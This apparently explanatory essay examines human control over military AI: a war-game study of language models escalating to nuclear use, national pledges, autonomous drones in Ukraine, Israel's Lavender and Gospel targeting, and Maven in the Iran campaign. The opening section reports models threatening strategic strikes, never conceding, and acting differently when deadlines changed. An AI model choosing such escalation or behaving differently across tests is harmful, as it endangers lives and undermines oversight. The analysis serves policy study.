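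On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both models moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the rival was not told it was accidental.

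At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents pushed already extreme choices to the top of the scale. Claude never reached it, though it threatened strategic nuclear attack in 64% of its games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side made a nuclear threat or went further, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

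GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne concludes that a model may seem restrained in one test and be aggressive in another, so testers should vary the time limit as well as the scenario.

However, the deadline was a number of turns, so the models did not have to think faster. The experiment therefore shows how they behave when defeat is approaching, not how they would judge an alarm in six minutes. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other details in those scenarios.

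The rules encouraged escalation too. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The models had no population to protect or voters to face. No humans played the same game, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful, although Payne cites earlier work in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. The sample was also small, at 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested.

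Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects the models to help assess escalation and communicate in a crisis. A leader who follows a model's advice under pressure still formally makes the decision, but may never hear of a possible concession if the model does not suggest it.

### What governments have promised

The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made a similar promise for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In October 2024, the Biden administration also barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

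China had resisted making a public declaration until 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt) quotes this wording from the White House.

The two governments have continued to discuss AI under Donald Trump. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in November Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement but vaguer, since a person can be involved without being in control.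 Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025, when it adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico, with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this, and put the subject on the agenda for 2026. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

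None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it in the earlier committee vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Three of these governments had promised the human control that the resolution demanded. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to the Trump administration's wider resistance to international controls on AI.

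On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the conference. Some US senators have proposed a law that would ban AI from making launch decisions.

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real, and a government could give that job to a machine without breaking the statement. It could also let a machine rank options or draft advice for the leader. The American, British and French pledges also cover actions that inform the decision, but they do not define which actions are critical or how much a person must be able to check. Outsiders cannot verify compliance with any of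 these pledges, and the General Assembly's resolution cites no pledge from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the United States and China should also discuss how AI could cause escalation and how to handle its errors. They could start by agreeing that no warning reaches a leader until an officer has checked it against data from a sensor that doesn't depend on the same software. Each country could adopt that rule without revealing its launch procedures, although a missile from a nearby submarine might leave too little time for the check.

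## Ukraine: drones that lose contact with their operators

Unlike a leader who has very little time to respond to a nuclear warning, a drone pilot in Ukraine often has enough time to choose a target but may then lose contact with the drone. The main cause is radio jamming, which both armies use heavily. Engineers on both sides have responded with drones that can finish an attack on their own and, more recently, with some that also select the target.

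### How the link fails

The most common attack drone in this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view and steers the drone into the target. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another carries the video back.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone and its operator use. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) report in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compared this to drowning out an Eminem song by playing another rapper at the same speed. Hills and the curve of the earth can also block the signal as the drone descends, when the pilot most needs to see the target.

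When a drone loses contact with its operator, its programming determines whether it crashes, flies on or turns back to the last place where it had a signal. Secret's unit exploited this last response by switching its jammer on and off, which kept a drone circling until it ran out of fuel. The unit also imitated the Russian operators' signals, and for a time one false command made drones disconnect from their operators and fall to the ground.

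### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, a person marks the target and software flies the last part of the attack. A New York Times article reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes how this works with Underdog, a small module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones:

1. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen.
2. The pilot places a cursor over the target, and a window shows a close-up.
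3. The pilot selects "pixel lock", and the software takes over the steering.
4. The software follows the target in the camera image and corrects the drone's course until it hits.

In a test on farmland, an unarmed drone repeatedly chased a moving car without help, and the pilot took back control just before each impact. The conditions were easy, with daylight, slow speeds and no other traffic. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units by the end of 2025.

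The same article describes an attack near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. For the third attempt, a different crew used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator compared the camera image with a map, agreed on which building to hit and released the drone. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building's wall.

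Russia also uses terminal guidance on a large scale. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. After the operator marks a target, the standard software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. It does not identify the shape as a tank or a car, so if it lost the target and picked up another vehicle nearby, it could not detect the mistake.

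A drone with terminal guidance has a human in the loop when the pilot marks the target. After that, the human is on the loop while the link holds, because the pilot can still take over, and out of the loop once it fails. NORDA's early modules worked over 400 metres, and by summer 2025 its software could manage 2,000. At 70 miles an hour, the top speed the Times gives for small quadcopters, a drone covers those distances in about 13 and 64 seconds. The longer range lets the pilot hand over control earlier, but the pilot then sees a smaller image of the target when marking it and may be out of contact for longer.

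### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

The best-known figures come from Bondar's earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). It reports that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The average number of drones needed for one success is 1 divided by the success rate, so it would fall from between five and ten to fewer than two. This roughly matches the study's statement that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

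The study describes success as "three to four times more likely", but a rise from 15% to 75%, the midpoints of its ranges, is fivefold. Bondar drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Both groups know the weapons well, but the manufacturers want to sell them and the officials had a policy of buying them. Interviews also can't rule out that the units with the new modules had better crews or easier targets.

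The success rate also depends on which flights people count. Suppose half of all drones are lost before they get close enough to lock on, and 75% of the rest hit. The success rate is then 75% for attacks that reached lock-on, but about 38% for all launches.

Soldiers and technicians who worked with these weapons told the Times that the weapons tended to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. The large improvement is still plausible under jamming, because the software can do better than a pilot who has lost the video feed. It should not be expected everywhere, since a skilled pilot with a clear signal may do better than the software.

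A high success rate also doesn't mean that the drone hits only its target. Bondar notes that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. That may be accurate enough to strike a gun in a field, but not a vehicle parked beside an occupied house.

### Drones that choose their own targets

A drone that steers itself does not necessarily choose what to attack. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can compare the ground below with stored images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. If a person has entered the target beforehand, the software only has to find the way there, whereas an autonomous weapon also selects the target. By late 2026 there was evidence that both sides had such weapons, though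 the quality of the evidence differed greatly between them.

| Drone or test | Side | What the software does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog module | Ukraine | Follows a target that the pilot marked | A reporter watched a test; the company listed hits |
| Standard Molniya | Russia | Follows a target that the operator marked | Open sources and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers |
| V2U | Russia | Searches for and selects targets | Ukrainian examination of captured drones |
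| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | Russia | Selects a target near a place that the operator entered | Ukrainian examination of wreckage and code |
| "Terminator mode" | Ukraine | Attacks whatever it detects | One industry figure's account |
| Tests in Crimea | Ukraine | Selects targets | A former minister's statement |

The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a small Nvidia computer that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and people. Bondar (2026) reports that examples captured in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of contacting an operator. She also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. But drones captured that June and July still had mobile-network modems, so an operator may have been involved in the May attack.

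The best-documented deaths occurred on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. The drones in the attack had no antennas and sent no radio signals. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable send none either, so the onboard computer is stronger evidence of autonomy. Its unencrypted code showed which objects the software could recognise and attack. The investigators were Ukrainian, and the reporters photographed modules from two other drones, not the one that killed the civilians.

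According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was supposed to find propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded. The deaths therefore resulted from a human decision to attack a petrol station in a city, followed by a steering error. A pilot watching the video might have avoided the building or called off the attack, but might also have hit the tanks and killed more people.

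The evidence for Ukraine's own autonomous attacks is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a single test mission about two years earlier, based on an account by Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defence industry figure. He said that the drones had no link or video once the autonomous mode was on, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. Since the drones sent back no video, somebody must have learned of the deaths in another way, perhaps from a separate drone.

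Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported deaths from those tests. Fedorov lost his post in the summer but expected Ukraine to keep relying on drones and robots (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

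These weapons are still a small part of the drone war. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target.

### Interceptors and groups of drones

Ukraine also uses small drones to ram or blow up Russian ones in the air. Automating these interceptors raises fewer objections, as automation does in missile defence. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 100 companies can now train interceptor software on Ukrainian combat footage of flying targets. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a planned battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only for the last step.

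One person could struggle to approve every interception during a large attack. If each approval took ten seconds, 64 of them would take almost 11 minutes, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second would travel 32 km in that time. The battery would need several people to give approvals, or its operator would have to approve interceptions in groups, as Hill and Gerras predict overloaded operators will do.

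Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets one pilot send dozens of drones to an area and keep them hovering there before an attack on ground targets. In a training exercise that the Times watched, one team gathered two drones this way and another gathered three. The plan was for pilots to then fly each drone to its target by hand.

This lets a pilot make more attacks without having less time to decide on each one. The flight from launch to final approach often takes more than 20 minutes, so a pilot who flies each drone the whole way can make about three attacks an hour. If the drones are already waiting nearby and each final approach takes two minutes, the same pilot could make up to 30 an hour until the batteries run out or the pilot loses concentration. But Pasika relies on radio, so jamming could still interrupt it.

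### Who watches the video

Drones also produce far more video than analysts can watch. Delta, the Ukrainian military's system for sharing information about the battlefield, receives tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day, according to Bondar's 2025 study. Commanders see the enemy positions identified from this data on a digital map.

A Defence Ministry team called Avengers turned some of this material into training data. Volunteers and companies helped label Russian equipment in the images, following common rules for details such as season and resolution. The team kept a separate set of images for testing, some showing tanks under camouflage or in bushes. It found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Drone makers can train their own software on selected images inside the ministry's protected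 system.

For live video, the software moves footage of fighting or large troop movements to the front of the queue and footage of empty fields to the back. In 2025 people still did most of the classifying of what the cameras showed and most of the recording on the map. They also decided whether to attack. But they may never look at the footage the software puts last, so a mistake there could go unnoticed.

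Zvook, Ukraine's network of microphones for detecting aircraft, has a similar weakness. It recognises the sound of drones and missiles and typically reports them within 12 seconds. Many radar crews keep their radars off until Zvook reports something, because a radar that is on attracts Russian attacks. The crews can then use radar to identify a false alarm, but if the microphones miss a drone, the radar may still be off and miss it too.

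Collecting more data can improve the software, but it also has to be tested on the kinds of objects it must tell apart. A team can use pictures of hidden tanks to test whether a model finds tanks, but it needs pictures of ambulances and tractors to measure how often the model mistakes them for tanks. A mislabelled image can also have wider effects than a pilot's mistake in one attack, because it can affect every drone that uses the resulting model.

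### Does jamming make autonomy necessary?

Fedorov told the Times that Ukraine must field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. The argument is that a drone under human control is useless if the enemy can cut the link. This is persuasive for the last stage of an attack, because the alternative to an AI-powered drone at Borysivka was one that crashed before it reached the building.

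Engineers have also found a way to keep the link. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and commands and video travel through the cable as light, which radio jamming cannot affect. The pilot can see the target and change course until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard also includes the brigade that flew the Bumblebee at Borysivka, so it uses both solutions.

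Cable spools of 10 to 20 km are common, and longer ones exist, but each extra kilometre of cable adds weight. Suppose a drone can lift 3 kg and the cable and spool weigh 100 grams per kilometre. A 10 km spool leaves 2 kg for explosives, a 20 km spool leaves 1 kg, and a 30 km spool leaves nothing. The weight also drains the battery faster, and the cable can snag on trees or break. Bondar's 2026 study gives ranges of up to 80 km for the Molniya-2 and 40–60 km for the battery-powered V2U, farther than most cables reach.

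Jamming is therefore a weak reason for giving up control within 10 or 20 km of the pilot, and a better one at longer distances. Even there, it mainly justifies software that can navigate to a target a person has chosen and finish the attack. A person can choose a fixed target, such as a fuel depot, before launch. The case for letting software select the target is strongest for a vehicle that may have moved by the time the drone arrives, but with the drone out of contact, nobody can check whether the software has found the right vehicle.

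Ukraine also wants autonomy because Russia has far more soldiers, so better protection against jamming would not end the demand for drones that need fewer people. Bondar found broad agreement among Ukrainian commanders that machines should replace people in direct combat. Every fibre-optic drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, according to Bondar's 2025 study, whereas learning to fly by hand takes much longer.

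### Between lock-on and impact

The laws of war forbid attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered. They also require attackers to call off a strike if they discover that the target is civilian or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A pilot with a working link to the drone can follow both rules. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Guerrilla Drone Warfare Is Spurring a US Military Shift* describes a drone that dropped water and a note to a Russian soldier, then led the soldier out of a trench to surrender.

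A drone that has locked on and lost its link cannot respond in this way unless its software recognises surrender. Software like the Molniya's does not even distinguish between kinds of target, so the drone will continue if the soldier raises both hands. The operator also cannot turn the drone away if a child runs towards a vehicle it is following.

Like a drone that has lost contact with its pilot, an artillery shell cannot be recalled, and it may be in the air for as long as the drone is out of contact. But a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, while a guided drone follows its target and may strike somewhere else. Suppose a pilot locks on to a lorry 2,000 metres away, which then drives off at 50 km an hour. A drone flying at 70 miles (113 km) an hour would need almost two minutes to catch it, and the lorry would travel about 1.6 km in that time. A lorry that was on an empty road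 when the pilot chose it could be in a village when the drone hits it.

Limits set before launch, the kind of advance control that Wood defends, could reduce this danger. Designers could make the drone abandon the chase after a certain distance or when it leaves a permitted area. Commanders could allow lock-on against vehicles and gun positions but not against individual soldiers, who can surrender. They could also require pilots to wait until the drone is within 400 metres, which would reduce the time without control to about 13 seconds against a stationary target. But a jammer that works beyond 400 metres would cut the link before the pilot was allowed to lock on, and the drone would fail in the situation that terminal guidance was meant to handle.

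## Gaza: target recommendations approved in seconds

An Israeli intelligence officer who reviewed targets in Gaza has described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a bombing. Officers in this role could hold a recommendation back until they had looked into it, if their superiors let them, whereas jamming can prevent a drone pilot in Ukraine from checking a target a second time.

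The war began after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 11-day war of May 2021. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

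Two systems helped find these targets. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other objects, and Lavender concerns people. Both are decision support systems with a human in the loop, and Human Rights Watch (2024) does not class them as autonomous weapons.

Most of what outsiders know about how these systems are used comes from unnamed officers. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call published in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war. In December 2024 the Washington Post published its own investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. It supports much of the earlier reporting, although some of the same people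 may have spoken to the earlier reporters too.

### From surveillance data to a list of targets

The Gospel combines predictions from hundreds of algorithms, which search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military objects. An analyst vets the resulting coordinates, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a "target bank". A former officer told the Post that the software could do a week's work in 30 minutes. For instance, it could search thousands of satellite images for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. According to +972 Magazine, the Gospel also recommended bombing the homes of suspected militants.

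Lavender, as Abraham describes it, works in four steps:

1. Officers supply data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software learns which features they share, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with another militant or often changing phones.
3. It looks for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gives nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100.
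4. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, developers label known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The unlabelled group contains both civilians and unidentified militants, so the software has no set of confirmed civilians to learn from.

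Lavender can therefore mistake people who resemble militants for militants. Abraham's sources said it sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". War also makes some features less informative. Frequent changes of address could raise a person's score, but the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people by late November 2023, so many civilians were moving too.

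Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the phones of marked people and alerted officers when those people entered their homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does this, but did not confirm how it works.

### How many targets, and how many errors

The often-quoted rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who was describing the war of May 2021, not this one. The daily rate is 730 times the yearly one, but it covers only 11 days, or about 1,100 targets. Kochavi said only that the army had at times created 50 targets a year. In 2014 it attacked more than 5,000 in 51 days, so it could already find more than 50 a year in wartime.

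The figure of 37,000 people comes from B., a senior officer who used Lavender. It was a peak, and the number changed as officers moved the threshold. B. told Abraham that at lower thresholds the list included police and civil defence workers who did not really endanger soldiers.

The error rate comes from a test about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers use the list without examining the evidence behind each name. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would be wrongly marked.

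The sample was large enough to give a fair estimate. If it contained 300 people, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 13%. But the estimate applies only to the threshold in use at the time, and a lower threshold would normally produce more mistakes. +972 Magazine reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Even if all of them were on the list, 7,000 of its 37,000 names, or 19%, belonged to people outside Hamas. Some of those people may have been members of Islamic Jihad.

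The army also could not easily learn from its mistakes. After a strike on a person in earlier wars, intelligence staff checked whether the target had died and how many civilians had been killed. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for suspected junior militants to save time.

### What the reviewers checked

Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Two people told the Post that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one when the war began. Another said that at times the target only had to be male. "In the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half," this person said, and sometimes "they cut all the work".

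B. described the same check to Abraham. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a female voice on the phone meant that the machine had made a mistake. B. did dozens of these 20-second checks a day and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could not detect what B. described as the most common error, in which a militant had given the phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

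Suppose that a tenth of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women. The voice check would remove those 370 and leave 3,330. If instead one piece of human intelligence exposed 60% of the errors, 1,480 would remain, and a second, independent piece that was equally effective would reduce that to 592. Both percentages are invented to illustrate how much a second source can reduce errors.

The 20-second approval time applied to suspected junior militants, not to every target in Gaza. The Post reported that vetting recommendations from the two systems took between three minutes and five hours.

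Officers also used software to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. According to Abraham, one program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share who had apparently left the neighbourhood. Suppose ten people lived in each of two houses and half of the 20 have left. The program would count five in each house, but all ten who stayed may be sheltering in one. An officer with a limit of five civilian deaths could then approve a strike that kills ten.

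Two of Abraham's sources said that, in the first weeks, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Under that rule, even an error-free list would not have protected the militants' families.

### The Israeli reply

The IDF (2024) calls the claim that these systems select targets by themselves "completely false". Its explanation, updated in October 2026, describes several human decisions. The Gospel suggests an object, and an analyst independently examines the basis for the suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then weighs each strike's military advantage against the expected civilian harm and decides whether to attack. By this account, Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

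In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions. The two statements are compatible only if the tool is separate from the Lavender database, and Human Rights Watch is not certain that the tool and the database are the same.

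Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is mainly about how carefully people checked the targets. Both sides could be partly right, because the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. If a unit counted listening to a voice as an independent examination, it could have formally followed the procedure.

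A commander's approval does not guarantee a second look either. A former senior official told the Post that intelligence reports to commanders did not state whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so commanders could not tell which targets needed closer scrutiny.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The most useful records would be the time spent on each approval and the share of recommendations that analysts rejected, but the IDF's explanation gives neither. A later overview by IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, still relies on the investigative reports to describe both systems.

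### How long a longer check would have taken

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked in the "target factory" around the clock early in the war. The table divides the review of 37,000 names among 300 people.

| Time per name | Total person-hours | Hours for each of 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 62 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 617 |

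At 30 minutes a name, the whole unit would have needed about five 12-hour shifts to review the list. But not everyone in the unit vetted targets, and those who did had other work. If only 100 people were available, the review would have taken about 15 shifts. By the review-capacity formula, the army could have made time for it by adding staff or accepting fewer targets a day.

The IDF also did not need to check all 37,000 people before attacking anyone. At 430 attacks a day, 100 reviewers working 12 hours each would have had almost three hours per target. The historian Adam Raz calculated that the IDF hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. Even if it had kept up that rate all day, those reviewers would have had 25 minutes per target.

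B.'s workload supports the same conclusion. Sixty approvals take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, they would fill a ten-hour shift, which is demanding but possible if other staff estimate the civilian harm.

The reviewers also needed the skills to use the extra time. Three people told the Post that Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists in favour of engineers. An internal audit found that some of the unit's language software misunderstood slang. New analysts take time to train, so part of the shortage in October 2023 resulted from staffing decisions years earlier.

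### Who set the pace

Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, had argued in a book that people were a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and that no number of staff could produce enough targets a day in wartime, though how many are enough depends on policy. In earlier wars the army marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, a few dozen people whom analysts could investigate one by one. After 7 October, according to Abraham's sources, it decided to mark every member of Hamas's armed wing regardless of rank. That change raised the number of decisions from dozens to tens of thousands.

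Staff also faced demands for a steady supply of targets and were reportedly judged by their output. "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets'," B. said. On days when too few people scored high enough, officers lowered the threshold for attack. Another source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, without orders from above, because the number of attacks had fallen.

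The reported attacks on homes often left time for checking, unlike an attack on a rocket crew. Officers put people on a list and could have examined the evidence while waiting for them to go home. In one case, tracking showed a man at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. without anyone confirming that he was still there. He had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families were in the building.

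Abraham's sources said the army later stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure. One said the bombing of these targets lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. This timing is hard to reconcile with other accounts, in which officers received permission to rely on Lavender about two weeks into the war. By either account, the army could slow down when it wanted to.

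Some officers defended the fast approvals. One said a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Santoro's argument that machines apply rules more consistently than people under stress. But the people who lowered the threshold were under the same stress, and the software could not correct for that. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war and so saves lives. That is a reason to search quickly for rocket launchers, but it applies less to people whom one source called "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting.

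### What counts as a feasible check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duty of precaution in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. The article also requires calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Human Rights Watch notes that the duty of precaution is also part of customary law, and the IDF says its own procedures require feasible precautions.

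The treaty does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified it, it said the word meant what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The IDF similarly says it reduces civilian harm as far as is feasible "in the operational circumstances ruling at the time". Its lawyers could argue that the circumstances of October 2023 included a recent massacre, continuing rocket fire, an imminent ground invasion, and more suspected militants than analysts could investigate.

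The last of these is the hardest to accept as a limit because commanders created it. If an army can count its own pace of attack among the circumstances, it can reduce its duty to check by attacking more targets a day. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal offered a better standard: the duty is high but not absolute, and commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. By that standard, what is feasible depends on how many analysts an army assigns as well as how long each has to check a target.

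Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice breached the duty of precaution. They add that, because the army knew of the 10% error rate, it accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. This argument goes too far on its own, because an army that makes 10,000 careful attacks with a 1% error rate can also be virtually certain that about 100 will be mistaken. The stronger objection is that the army had the means to make further checks, which would have caught some of Lavender's errors. The law also presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and this presumption is difficult to apply if nobody looks at the evidence.

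*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, 2026) discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates humanitarian law. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Reviewing each strike separately can miss the most important choices, such as marking every rank, approving the list based on one sample, and cutting the required sources. Article 57 covers those who plan attacks, so it can apply to the commanders who made these choices as well as to the officer who had 20 seconds to review a target.

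One way to judge whether a check was feasible is to consider what harm the delay would have caused. If a crew is preparing to launch a rocket, waiting another half-hour may lead to deaths in Israel. Delaying an attack on a junior member asleep at home would usually have done little harm beyond taking up the analyst's time, and it might even have been easier to attack him later, away from his family. Some checks would have been even less burdensome. A soldier told the Post that without AI the military might have phoned people to see whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

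## The Iran campaign of 2026: a thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is over twice the daily average the IDF reported for its first five weeks in Gaza. American staff prepared many of the attacks with the Maven Smart System, decision support software that helps them find, rank and approve targets. The strikes hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab that US databases still listed as part of a military site.

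### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software was meant to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in the footage for them. Google worked on the project until protests led it to withdraw in 2018, and the software company Palantir took its place. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes two results of the programme: computer-vision algorithms trained on drone video, and the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of data in a single display.

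In outline, the system takes a target through these steps:

1. It collects drone video, satellite images, radar data and written reports and shows them on one map, along with entries from military databases.
2. Algorithms mark objects such as vehicles. Fixed sites such as bases can come straight from the databases.
3. The software proposes targets and ranks them, and staff assemble a file on each one.
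4. It suggests which available weapon to use.
5. Reviewers check the file, and a commander approves or rejects the attack.

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials confirmed two of these uses in Iran: identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons. The system has a human in the loop.

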